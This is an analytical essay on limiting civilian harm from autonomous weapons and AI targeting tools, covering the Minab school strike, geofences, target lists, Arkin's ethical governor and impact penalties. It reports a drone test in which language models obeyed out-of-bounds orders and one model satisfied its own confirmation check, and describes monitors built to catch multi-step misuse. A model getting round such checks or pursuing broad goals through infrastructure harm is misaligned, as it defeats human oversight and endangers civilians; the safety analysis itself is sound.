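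The Pentagon has not published its findings. An officer from outside Central Command submitted an investigation report in April, Cohen writes, and Central Command kept it. By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a strike of this importance. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the delay came from failures going back years. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold them until after the November elections. On 26 November, after the elections, the findings were still unpublished, O'Connor writes.

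### Could a goal-driven strike stay hidden?

In these cases, people set the goals that came closest to being broad. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armies use targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and don't use them to assess whether more strikes bring victory. Maximizing the number of targets is the kind of proxy goal that can lead a system astray, but here commanders chose it. In Gaza, +972 Magazine reported in November 2023 that the Israeli army had bombed residential towers and public buildings partly so that civilians would put pressure on Hamas, and that an AI system called the Gospel helped to produce targets quickly. The army insists that it attacks only military targets. If the report is accurate, officers did the instrumental reasoning and the software supplied targets.

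The lack of a public case involving weapons is informative, because the weapons in service mostly just match target profiles. Analysts can also learn something about what a weapon could do by examining its wreckage.

If a commander approves a target proposed by a decision-support system, outsiders cannot distinguish the strike from one that an officer thought of. Only the software's instructions, its list of alternatives and its scores would reveal the difference, and armies do not publish them. In the Minab case, according to Cohen's sources, Central Command restricted even the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers. Software could therefore already have chosen a wide strike to meet its goal without anyone outside the military knowing, and perhaps without the commander knowing either.

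### Which limits would have prevented the harm?

The table below applies three common limits to the cases with enough detail to judge. Apart from the British board's finding on the Tornado, the answers are inferences from the reported causes.

| Case | Smaller area | Narrower target list or profile | Stricter approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado | No, friendly jets shared the airspace | Probably, by the British board's reasoning | Perhaps, but the crew had only a minute |
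| Patriot and the F/A-18 | No, for the same reason | Unlikely, since the software reported a missile that did not exist | Probably, if firing had needed a separate order |
| Lavender, on the officers' account | Yes, if it had excluded family homes | Yes, with a higher score threshold | Only with real checks and a lower limit on civilian deaths |
| School in Minab | No, the school was beside the base | No, the list showed it as military | Yes, if approval had required current data |

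Minab is the hardest case for the usual proposals. The ICRC's rule that autonomous weapons may strike only objects that are military by nature would not have protected the school even if planners had applied it to this list, because the database described the school as part of a naval base. Approval rules also existed, as American practice requires legal review and sign-off, usually by a three-star commander, according to the Post.

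A better rule would give each target record an expiry date. After that date, the system would withhold the coordinates until an analyst had compared the record with recent images. The military already had warnings, but commanders could bypass them, so this block would have to be one they could not switch off, even when rushed. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts also want an automated comparison with public maps, which could flag a school for human review. These checks would have left fewer targets available on the first day. That is a real military disadvantage, and commanders reportedly skipped the warnings to avoid it.

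Checking also requires staff. According to Lawfare, the Pentagon adopted a plan in 2022 to reduce civilian harm, partly by using AI, and then hired about 166 people for that work. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Nobody has shown that the missing staff would have caught this record. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for civilian-protection features in AI tools, and so do not get them.

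Up-to-date data and careful checks protect a school by showing that it is not a military objective, but they give much less protection to a dual-use object such as a power station.

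## How much do limits on area, time and number of strikes reduce the harm?

Limits on area, time and number of strikes can greatly reduce how often an autonomous weapon attacks civilian objects by mistake. They do much less to reduce the harm when the weapon destroys a power station it has correctly identified, because a blackout can spread beyond the search area and last long after the weapon has switched off.

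### How armies set these limits

Crews can limit the area, time and number of strikes before launching the Brimstone, a British missile for destroying armoured vehicles. According to Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, the crew enters the target's expected position, the points where the missile starts and stops searching, and a point where it destroys itself. The crew also chooses how many missiles to fire, up to the twelve that one jet carries. The missiles can all search the same area, search different areas, or each attack a different vehicle in a column.

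When the target is out of the crew's sight, the Brimstone missile strikes vehicles it finds inside a "kill box", according to CSIS, an American think tank. Brimstone began as a fire-and-forget weapon, but an upgrade let crews mark a target with a laser instead, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*. It is still in service on Typhoon jets, and in October 2026 Britain's defence ministry said it was cleared for use on the Protector drone, Think Defence reports.

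A loitering munition can fly only until its fuel runs out. The LAM, which the US Army was developing in the early 2000s, was meant to cruise for 45 minutes, according to Schulz (2003) in *Cooperative Control Simulation Validation Using Applied Probability Theory*. A landmine has no fuel limit, so it needs a timer that blows it up (self-destruction) or disables it (self-neutralisation). As a backup, designers can make the mine depend on a battery that runs flat.

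A munition that destroys itself in its attack can strike only once, but an army can launch many of them. LOCAAS, an American project from the late 1990s, aimed for each munition to search 50 square kilometres and each fighter to carry sixteen, according to programme goals on the Federation of American Scientists website. One aircraft could therefore have released sixteen weapons that together searched 800 square kilometres. A cap on area or strikes has to apply to the whole operation to limit its total harm.

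Drones and aircraft can also have a geofence, a boundary that software compares with the vehicle's position. *GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (2026) simulated a drone inside a square set by four GPS coordinates. The drone descended as it approached the edge and reached the ground at the boundary. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flight tests on an F-16 with a pilot aboard. When the pilot flew towards the boundary, the software rolled the jet until it was flying parallel to the boundary, and the jet stayed inside the geofence in every test. An armed drone also needs a limit on where its missiles may land, because it could fire at targets outside the geofence without leaving it.

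Geofences can also work when a language model commands the drone. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) ran 110 trials in which a model received an order to send a drone out of bounds. The model declined in 48 trials. It issued the command in the other 62, and the server's geofence blocked it every time. A confirmation code was less safe than the geofence because the model could satisfy that check itself. Grok 4.20, with its reasoning disabled, returned the code the server had sent it and cut the motors of a drone on the ground.

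### The arithmetic of wrongful matches

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapon searches for military trucks in an area with 0.5 civilian lookalikes per square kilometre, and has a 1 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a target. The expected number of false matches is the density of lookalikes times the area searched times the chance of a false match. *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) uses the same formula.

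- In 100 square kilometres: 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5
- In 10 square kilometres: 0.5 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05

If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful match falls from 39 per cent to 5 per cent.

This calculation covers one quick sweep. If the weapon stays longer, traffic brings new lookalikes. The larger box contains 50 lookalikes at any moment. Suppose another 50 drive in every hour. The smaller box contains five. If both boxes are square, the smaller one's sides are about a third as long, so about 16 lookalikes drive in each hour. The table gives the expected number of wrongful matches if the weapon examines every vehicle once.

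| Area | One quick sweep | One hour | Six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 km² | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Cutting the area to a tenth reduces the expected number of wrongful matches by a factor of 10 in one quick sweep, but only by a factor of 3.5 over six hours, because vehicles passing through a small area leave it quickly and others replace them. Area and time limits therefore work best together. Going from six hours in the large area to one quick sweep of the small one reduces the expected number by a factor of 70.

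A cap of two strikes limits the worst case to two wrongful strikes, even if every estimate in the calculation is wrong. In the large box over six hours, the cap also lowers the expected number of wrongful strikes from 3.5 to about 1.8, assuming the weapon uses none of its strikes on real targets.

### When errors come together

The calculation assumes that lookalikes are scattered at random and that the weapon misjudges each one independently. It also needs estimates that fit the place where the weapon is used. Jacques points out that false attacks would be much rarer for a munition seeking a missile launcher in the desert than for one seeking a command van near a motorway junction.

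The riskier assumption is that errors are independent. Suppose that in one mission out of a hundred, fog makes the software misread all fifty lookalikes in the large box, and that it makes no mistakes otherwise. The average is still 0.5 wrongful matches per mission, but all fifty happen in the same mission. A cap of two strikes would reduce the average number of wrongful strikes per mission from 0.5 to 0.02. If the errors were independent, the same cap would only reduce it to 0.48. The cap therefore matters most when the other estimates are wrong, which is a good reason to have one even if the expected number of wrongful strikes looks tiny.

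Correlated errors also make it less effective to have one munition check another. Jacques gives an example with three kinds of lookalike, which a munition mistakes for a target 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent on average in the assumed mix. An object that one munition has misidentified is more likely to be of a confusing kind, so a second munition repeats the mistake 14.5 per cent of the time. Both are therefore wrong about 1.45 per cent of the time, rather than the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. This is still much better than one munition alone, but two copies of the same software looking from the same angle could make the same mistakes far more often. Jacques recommends sending the munitions along different paths.

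### The legal reason for the same limits

Lawyers support these limits for a different reason. The user has to judge every possible strike when activating the weapon, and later changes in the facts can invalidate that judgement. The ICRC argues that such changes become more likely and larger as the area and duration grow, which is one reason its proposed treaty includes limits. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 also requires limits on time and area.

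*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) argues that a weapon that operates for long periods needs a narrower target profile and a smaller area to compensate. If its targets can gain or lose military status, as a bridge can, someone must also control the surroundings in real time.

A smaller area also makes the legal assessment easier. In the earlier example of a sector with forty possible targets, the user had to consider 780 pairs of targets whose losses might interact. A box containing ten of those targets has only 45 pairs. But a hospital outside the box may depend on a substation inside it, so the user has to study consequences beyond the area the weapon searches.

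### What happened with mines and cluster munitions

States have limited simple autonomous weapons by time and area since the Hague Convention of 1907 on automatic submarine contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. An unanchored mine had to become harmless within an hour of its user losing control of it, and an anchored one as soon as it broke loose. The convention also prohibited laying mines off an enemy's coast and ports solely to intercept commercial shipping. A navy could evade that rule by also claiming a military purpose, and both sides mined shipping routes heavily in the First World War.

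Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on landmines and booby traps, requires at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. No more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. In a field of 1,000 such mines, up to 100 may therefore remain after the first month. At most one should still work after the fourth month, but a farmer would have no way to tell it from the others.

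For mines without these timers, the protocol relied on fences, warning signs and monitoring. Boulanin and colleagues judge that these measures were ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians. Most states decided that restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. The ICRC reports a vast decrease in mine victims since then. The decrease followed both a ban and years of clearance, so it is weak evidence of how well timers alone would have worked.

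The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions combines several limits. It bans weapons that scatter many small bombs, but exempts those with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target object, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. The BONUS artillery shell, which releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles, is exempt. The warheads of the American CBU-105 bomb also search for vehicles, but each bomb carries forty of them, so the exemption does not cover it. Human Rights Watch found unexploded CBU-105 warheads in Yemen in 2015, despite their self-destruct features.

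The record on mines and cluster munitions suggests that limits built into a weapon work better than limits soldiers have to maintain around it. A fence around a minefield needs guards and repairs for as long as the mines stay live, but armies move on. The record also suggests that limiting numbers is not enough. The cluster munitions treaty allows up to nine submunitions only if they also meet restrictions on what each may attack. Neither treaty had to deal with a weapon that chooses which kinds of infrastructure to attack to achieve an effect.

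### What a box does not contain

The harm from a strike can spread beyond the area where a weapon is allowed to strike and last longer than the time it is allowed to operate. Suppose a system may strike only once, within one square kilometre and ten minutes. If the area contains a substation, a strike on it can cut off power and water to a city 30 kilometres away for weeks, even though the system obeyed all three limits. The false-match calculation would not include this harm, because it counts civilian objects that resemble targets, and the system identified the substation correctly.

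A small bridge carrying army trucks may look like an ordinary military objective in a drone's images, even if the region's only water main runs beneath the road. On the ICRC's reading of the law, the attacker must still take into account the foreseeable harm to the region, but the geofence restricts only where the weapon can strike.

A cap on strikes could even lead a system with a broad objective to choose a more harmful target. Suppose the system is ordered to stop forty supply trucks. It could hit them one by one, or destroy a regional substation to cut power to the depot that fuels them. It might choose the trucks if it had forty strikes, but if it had only one, destroying the substation would best serve the goal. A short time limit can have the same effect if the trucks would arrive over two days but a blackout works immediately. This argument is theoretical, and an area limit that excludes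 the substation would prevent the strike on it, but planners should not assume that fewer strikes always mean less harm.

A boundary set in GPS coordinates also depends on the receiver reporting the weapon's position correctly. An enemy can jam the GPS signal or imitate it with a false one, which is called spoofing. If spoofing shifts the reported position by five kilometres, the software will enforce the boundary in the wrong place. Jamming can also cut the radio link that a user needs to switch the weapon off. Boulanin and colleagues therefore argue that the threat of jamming makes limits inside the weapon more important, including fail-safes that trigger when it malfunctions or leaves its area. A timer needs neither a satellite nor a radio link, so it is more dependable under jamming than a geographic boundary.

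Civilians can move into even a perfectly placed box. If families fleeing a nearby town raise the density of lookalikes from 0.5 to 5 per square kilometre, the expected number of wrongful matches in the small box rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the same as in the large box before they fled. A short mission leaves less time for this to happen. On a longer mission, someone has to be watching and able to stop the weapon.

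### What tight limits cost

Officers have a serious objection to confining an autonomous weapon to a small area. The area won't contain the target if it is drawn in the wrong place, and a mobile launcher can drive out of it before the munition arrives. An enemy who works out the boundary can also shelter just beyond it.

Jacques's model shows how large the loss can be. In this example, which uses the same invented numbers, a single munition searches 100 square kilometres for one launcher. It always recognises the launcher, but it may be used up on a lookalike first. The results below come from his formula for the chance of reaching the target.

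| Search | Attacks the launcher | Attacks a civilian lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 km² | 79% | 21% |
| 10 km², chosen blindly | 10% | 5% |
| 10 km², known to contain the launcher | 98% | 2% |

Shrinking the box without better information about the launcher's location reduces civilian harm, but it reduces success even more. The munition attacks about one lookalike for every two launchers, compared with roughly one for every four in the large box. An army that launched more munitions to compensate would do more harm in total. If better reconnaissance places the launcher within the small box, civilian harm falls and success rises. The objection is therefore stronger against a fixed size limit than against a rule that the box may be no larger than the army's uncertainty about the target's location.

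Some loss of effectiveness may also be acceptable. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, calculated this trade-off for a munition whose designers can make its recognition software more or less cautious. With no limit on false attacks, the best setting gave a 53.5 per cent chance of attacking the real target and a 31.8 per cent chance of attacking a false one. Capping the chance of a false attack at 20 per cent, a reduction of more than a third, lowered the chance of attacking the real target by only about a tenth, to 48.3 per cent. False attacks include those on decoys and clutter, so the military has its own reason to prevent them.

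An army that cannot narrow down the target's position could search ten small boxes in turn, with a person activating the weapon for each one. If it searched all ten, the expected number of wrongful matches would still be 0.5. But someone could check fresh images before each activation, skip a box where refugees have gathered, and stop once the launcher is destroyed. This takes more time and staff, and it achieves nothing if an officer approves all ten boxes at the start.

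## Can limits on targets and tasks rule out attacks on infrastructure?

A limit on targets can stop an autonomous weapon from selecting infrastructure if it lists what the weapon may strike, rather than what it may not. Unlike a geographic boundary, such a list protects a substation from direct attack even inside the search area. But the list does not limit the indirect effects of a permitted strike, and it does not apply to planning software, which could still recommend bombing the substation.

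### Only objects that are military by nature

The ICRC proposes limiting autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature. These generally include enemy weapons, military radars, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. The restriction excludes anything that is a military objective only because of its location, use or purpose (the use the enemy intends for it), so an autonomous weapon could not select a bridge, a power station or a requisitioned truck, even when the law would let a commander attack it.

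The ICRC gives two main reasons for limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. First, a tank's contribution to the enemy's war effort varies little, whereas a requisitioned truck contributes only while it carries soldiers or supplies. Second, typical military equipment is easier to tell apart from civilian objects. Both make it more likely that whatever triggers the strike is a lawful target at that moment. To attack an object because of its purpose, the weapon's user would also have to know the enemy's intentions, and the ICRC argues that signs of those intentions vary too much to write into a target profile.

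States can object that the law permits attacks on objects that are military by use or purpose. In 2005, an arbitration commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia found that a new Eritrean power station, which Ethiopia had bombed in 2000, was a military objective. States can argue that if a pilot may bomb such a target, an autonomous weapon should be allowed to as well. The ICRC answers that the target's status can change between activation and strike, while the stored profile stays the same. For example, a truck that the army is using at noon will still match its profile at three o'clock, even if the army has since returned it to civilian use.

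This answer is more convincing for trucks than for power stations, because a power station may supply a military factory for months. Power stations are hard to judge because the weapon's sensors cannot detect whom they supply. But the restriction hinders armies less here, because power stations and bridges do not move. A commander can check whether attacking a particular bridge is lawful, then send an ordinary guided missile to its coordinates.

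The restriction has greater drawbacks when the targets are vehicles. If the enemy moves its ammunition in ordinary trucks, an autonomous weapon has to let them pass, even where jamming prevents a pilot from taking over. The enemy then has a reason to use more civilian trucks, which puts other drivers at greater risk from piloted drones and artillery. However, a weapon that could attack trucks by their shape would endanger the same drivers more directly.

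A treaty would also have to define which objects are military objectives "by nature". The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I lists depots, staff headquarters and communications centres among them. A communications centre might also carry a city's emergency calls, so a treaty would protect infrastructure better if it listed the permitted types of equipment than if it only used the phrase "by nature".

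### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

The "by nature" restriction is a list of permitted targets, but armies also keep lists of forbidden ones. American planners have a no-strike list of objects that the law protects, such as hospitals and schools. They also have a restricted target list of lawful targets that they may attack only under certain conditions, such as with a particular weapon or after higher approval.

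The two kinds of list differ most for objects that nobody foresaw. In the table, the permitted list contains known types of military radar, missile launcher and tank, and the forbidden list contains known hospitals, schools and waterworks.

| Object in the area | Permitted list | Forbidden list |
|---|---|---|
| Military radar of a known type | Open to attack | Open to attack |
| Known hospital | Protected | Protected |
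| Clinic that opened in a warehouse last week | Protected | Open to attack |
| Substation | Protected | Open to attack |
| New type of enemy launcher | Protected | Open to attack |

The last row shows the military price of a permitted list: it also spares enemy equipment that its authors did not know about.

A list of forbidden targets is especially weak when a system's objective is broad. Suppose a system is ordered to stop supply trains, and the list forbids strikes on power stations. It could still cut the railway's power by destroying the transmission line, or the gas pipeline that feeds the station. If planners add both to the list, it could destroy the grid's control centre. Each addition blocks one way to cause the blackout, and software that searches for the most effective option will tend to find the ways that remain.

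Forbidden lists also give no protection when they are missing or out of date. When American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the military's databases still had it at its old address. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without it. A weapon limited to a list of permitted targets would have nothing to attack if that list failed to load.

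A weapon recognises the objects on a permitted list only by their target profiles. The list protects the clinic in the warehouse only because a warehouse does not resemble a tank, but a civilian radar with a signal like a military one would still be in danger. Designers can combine the permitted list with a list of known protected objects, so that a weapon strikes only what matches a permitted profile and is not on the protected list.

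### Limits on the task

A task limit restricts which tasks a system may perform, such as searching for targets, tracking them, proposing them or striking them. It does not determine how broad the system's instructions are. A planning tool with no authority to strike may have a broad instruction, such as disrupting enemy logistics, and a weapon that may strike can be ordered to destroy a single radar.

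*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a format for writing such limits so that software can enforce them. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, an object and a condition, and allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. An example card for defence planning denies autonomous strikes and refers the designation of targets to a person. Software with this card could still recommend the power station, so the protection depends on whether that person rejects the recommendation. Limiting a system to searching has a similar weakness if a strike follows whenever it reports a target, as in the Vals AI test with the drone camera.

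A named task narrows the instruction itself if it specifies the action as well as the object. "Strike the radar at these coordinates" leaves the system little choice. "Silence the radar at these coordinates" names the same object, but the system could obey it by cutting power to the whole town. The second order is an effect-level instruction on the scale from a named object to a strategic aim.

A limit to a named task also has to prevent the system from choosing its own next task. Suppose a drone sent to strike a radar finds that the radar has gone. If the drone, or the software coordinating it, may choose a new task that serves the same campaign, the strike was only the first step of a broad objective. If neither may choose a new task, the drone has to return, wait for orders or destroy itself.

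*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to enforce such limits in a swarm. Each drone carries a digital credential that records its authority, and no system can pass on more authority than it holds. A lead drone with permission to attack only radars could not send another to attack a bridge. The mission plan also sets the area, the period and the classes of target, and a drone's authority lapses outside those limits even if it has lost contact with headquarters.

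The drawback is that a drone without authority to change targets may fly past a lawful one on its way home. Commanders can restore some flexibility by approving a few alternative targets before launch, which also lets lawyers check each one.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed an "ethical governor", a component that checks every proposed strike against written rules. It sits between the software that proposes to fire and the controls that release the weapon. Arkin's team built a prototype with US Army Research Office funding and demonstrated it in simulation in 2009.

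The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It then compares these with a set of prohibitions. Prohibitions from the laws of war stay in a permanent store, which nobody can change without two-key permission, while those from the rules of engagement can change with each mission. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the strike. If none does, it looks for an order that requires the attack, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and blocks the strike unless it finds one. The governor therefore blocks a strike on an object nobody foresaw unless the object fits one of those orders, much as a permitted list would.

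If the strike passes both checks, the governor estimates the damage from different weapons and release positions. It looks for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings, then compares that harm with a limit. The limit rises with the target's importance, from no collateral damage at level one to a high amount at level five.

In the demonstration, the underlying software tried to attack every enemy that a simulated drone identified. The drone first found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. They were inside an authorised kill zone, but the governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as cultural property. The drone then found a convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor searched for a release position from which a bomb would damage neither building, and allowed the strike even though it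 might kill the people in the taxi.

The demonstration showed that the checks work when the governor has accurate information about the target and its surroundings. Arkin's team acknowledged that reliable identification was a major assumption, and the weapons data and harm limits were hypothetical. Arkin told Hyman, a science and technology writer, that researchers get little or no feedback from the Pentagon on such projects and that only the Pentagon could say whether it planned to use this one.

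### Can a machine follow the laws of war?

Arkin, like Heller, would judge autonomous weapons against real soldiers, and argues that they could obey the law more often because they would not act out of fear or anger. In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024), of the US military academy at West Point, doubts that engineers can easily build such a machine. Soldiers who break the law usually understand what it requires, and Schieman considers that understanding an achievement that machines have generally not matched.

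Schieman identifies three difficulties. Legal rules range from precise commands to abstract principles. They also depend on words with no fixed meaning. Article 57(4) of Additional Protocol I, for example, requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air, so what it demands depends almost entirely on the word "reasonable". Finally, rules must be reconciled with each other. The Geneva Conventions protect vehicles that carry the medical emblem, but rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles at the scene of a fight. An unmarked vehicle may be collecting the wounded or recovering weapons, and neither rule alone settles whether soldiers may fire on it.

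Schieman points out that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct may learn only something close to the rule. It might avoid civilians in most situations without having learned that targeting them is always forbidden. Nobody could be sure which rule it had learned, and it might fail in a situation unlike its training. Schieman still has some sympathy for the view, which a commander might take, that a machine does not need to understand the law as long as its strikes are lawful.

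Language models have since weakened the argument about vague words. The best models in WARBENCH complied with the law in most cases, but their failures fit Schieman's worry that machines may learn a rule that is only roughly right. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has awarded seven contracts to find ways to measure whether autonomous weapons can follow ethical norms (DARPA, 2024). The programme's manager said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

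Schieman's argument is strongest against rules that call for judgement, such as the ban on excessive harm. A weapon can check whether a radar signal is on a permitted list without interpreting the word "reasonable". That is a good reason to give weapons simple rules, even though such rules will sometimes forbid a lawful strike.

### Recent work on rules that software can check

In much of the recent work, people interpret the law and software enforces the result. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), people write social, legal and ethical rules as a formal model, and a separate program uses the model to keep the system's behaviour within those rules. Blycha and colleagues apply a similar idea to military orders. Their mission plan pairs paragraphs of the written order with exact rules, and dedicated hardware on the drone blocks any manoeuvre that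 would break them. Their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper.

Other designs let a language model do the checking. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one at a simulated checkpoint. The software finds the three written rules whose wording best matches a command and gives them to a model, which proposes an action. A second copy of the same model, with different instructions, checks the result. The smallest of the four models tested succeeded every time and took about four seconds.

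This method could fail badly with infrastructure. A command to "cut the line at grid square 12" shares almost no words with a rule about protecting hospitals, so the software might never retrieve that rule. The second copy might also make the same mistake as the first.

Checking one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. Kekatos et al. give the example of an agent that obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo notes and then sends the aircraft across. Each step looks acceptable alone, but together they misuse the medical emblem. Their monitor tracks locations, the order of events and the content of texts. In each of two simulated military settings, casualty evacuation and logistics, all nine scripted attacks succeeded without the monitor and none succeeded with it. The monitor did not refuse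 any lawful sequence.

The same problem arises when either of two substations can supply a hospital alone, because a check that assesses each strike separately could approve both attacks. A monitor that kept a record of the first strike could block the second, but only if every action passed through it. Kekatos et al. found three software tools that could produce a restricted result without triggering the relevant check.

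### The hospital and its power line

Suppose a governor like Arkin's absolutely bans strikes on hospitals, and the system it controls has orders to cut power to an air-defence site. The site and a hospital share a power line, which crosses empty fields four kilometres from both. The system proposes to bomb a pylon in those fields.

A ban on hitting hospitals does not protect a pylon that supplies one with power, because the pylon is not a hospital and the blast will not reach one. Arkin's prototype governor calculated harm from the area around the explosion, so it would estimate no civilian casualties and allow the strike even on a target of the lowest importance. The hospital would then lose power, although the governor had enforced every rule correctly.

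Planners could add the power line to the forbidden list, but the hospital also needs water, fuel, oxygen deliveries and a road for ambulances. Listing everything it depends on would take a long time, and the list would soon be out of date. The "by nature" restriction avoids this work by excluding all pylons, pumps and bridges as targets. Infrastructure next to a permitted target is still at risk, because a weapon that may attack tanks can destroy a transformer by hitting a tank parked beside it.

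A rule on effects would address the harm directly, for example by forbidding any strike that leaves a hospital without power. It would cover the pylon, the transformer and any other target that nobody thought to list. But the system would have to forecast the effects of a strike, whereas a rule on objects requires it only to identify what it is about to hit. The forecast would depend on which lines supply the hospital, whether power can reach it another way, whether its generators work and how long repairs will take.

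Software with a map of the power grid could trace whether a pylon helps to supply a hospital. The monitor that Kekatos et al. built does a similar calculation. It traces paths through a network to check whether a confidential record could reach a forbidden place, and it allows for connections that open during the mission. But attackers may not have an up-to-date map of the enemy's grid, and in a well-connected grid almost every line helps to supply some hospital. A rule based only on connections would forbid nearly every strike on the grid, so a more selective rule has to estimate how likely a strike is to cause harm.

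Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule forbids any strike with more than a 5 per cent chance of leaving a hospital without power. If a strike cuts a power line to one hospital, whose backup generator has a 2 per cent chance of failing, the rule allows it. If the line supplies ten such hospitals and their generators fail independently, the chance that at least one loses power is about 18 per cent. The rule would forbid this strike only if it applied to the ten hospitals together rather than to each one separately. If a fuel shortage raises a generator's chance of failing to 20 per cent, the rule should forbid the strike even for one hospital, but the attacker probably cannot observe the fuel supply.

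A rule on effects therefore needs a default for missing information. In the monitor by Kekatos et al., a condition about an object's position counts as false if the object has no recorded location. If a targeting system used the same convention, a ban on harming hospitals would never protect one that was missing from the map. Refusing any strike for which the forecast lacks essential data would be safer. In wartime that would rule out most autonomous attacks on power and water systems, but the "by nature" restriction achieves this with a much simpler check. Forecasts are more useful to planning staffs, who may lawfully choose a power line as a target and have time to find out what depends on it.

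## Can the goal itself be written so that wide harm is avoided?

Engineers can write a goal so that a system gains less from causing wide harm, but the result depends on the harm estimates and the numbers people put into it. A boundary or target list blocks some plans without changing how the system ranks the rest. The methods below change that ranking, so they suit planning software better than munitions that only match target profiles.

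### A ceiling on harm

Under a constrained objective, the system chooses the plan most likely to succeed among those whose expected harm does not exceed a ceiling. In symbols, it maximises S(p) subject to H(p) ≤ c, where S(p) is plan p's chance of success, H(p) is the expected number of civilian deaths and c is the ceiling. If the mission is to keep an enemy airfield closed for a day, for example, the system chooses the plan most likely to keep it closed among those with at most c expected civilian deaths.

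| Plan | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crater the runway | 0.80 | 1 |
| Burn the fuel depot | 0.88 | 4 |
| Cut the district's power | 0.95 | 30 |

With a ceiling of five deaths, the system burns the depot. The ceiling rules out the power cut however much it would raise the chance of success, whereas a penalty for each death would allow it if the gain were large enough. But the ceiling would not prevent the power cut if the estimate left out deaths from the blackout, as in the river-crossing example, and so came to fewer than five.

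The system gives no weight to deaths below the ceiling. It accepts three more deaths at the depot for eight percentage points of success, and would accept them for one point. An attacker has a legal duty to choose the less harmful of two targets that offer a similar advantage, so a ceiling alone is not enough. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that could fill this gap. The method lets the system give up a limited amount of performance, called slack, to reduce side effects. With a ceiling of five deaths and a slack of ten points, the system would crater the runway, because that plan kills fewer people and its 0.80 chance of success is within ten points of the depot's 0.88.

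A ceiling on the expected toll can also allow a small chance of disaster. A plan with a 1 per cent chance of breaching a dam and killing 400 people has an expected toll of four, so it passes. Designers can add a second ceiling, on the probability of a very large toll.

The mathematics of constrained objectives is well established, but designers may not be able to specify every relevant constraint, as Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. A weapon constrained only by a limit on deaths, for example, could still destroy a water main and make thousands of people ill.

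### Penalties for changing the world

An impact penalty discourages change in general, so designers don't have to list every harm. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) write the agent's total reward as r − β × d(s; s′). Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent acts, and s′ is a baseline, usually the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures the difference between the two states, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty should stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, but still let it break eggs to make an omelette.

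Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is the probability that the agent can ever get from s to x. Suppose a robot that does nothing can still reach all ten states of a tiny world. If it pushes a box into a corner and cannot get it out again, it loses access to four of them, so d is 0.4. If it pushes the box aside, it loses access to one, so d is 0.1. If β is 2, the robot pushes the box into the corner only if that earns at least 0.6 more reward than pushing it aside.

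Turner and his co-authors proposed attainable utility preservation, which measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals:

R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ works like β. Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, but 4 and 7 if it acts. The changes add up to 7, which is 0.44 of the 16 the goals are worth if the agent does nothing. With λ at 0.67, the penalty for acting is 0.29.

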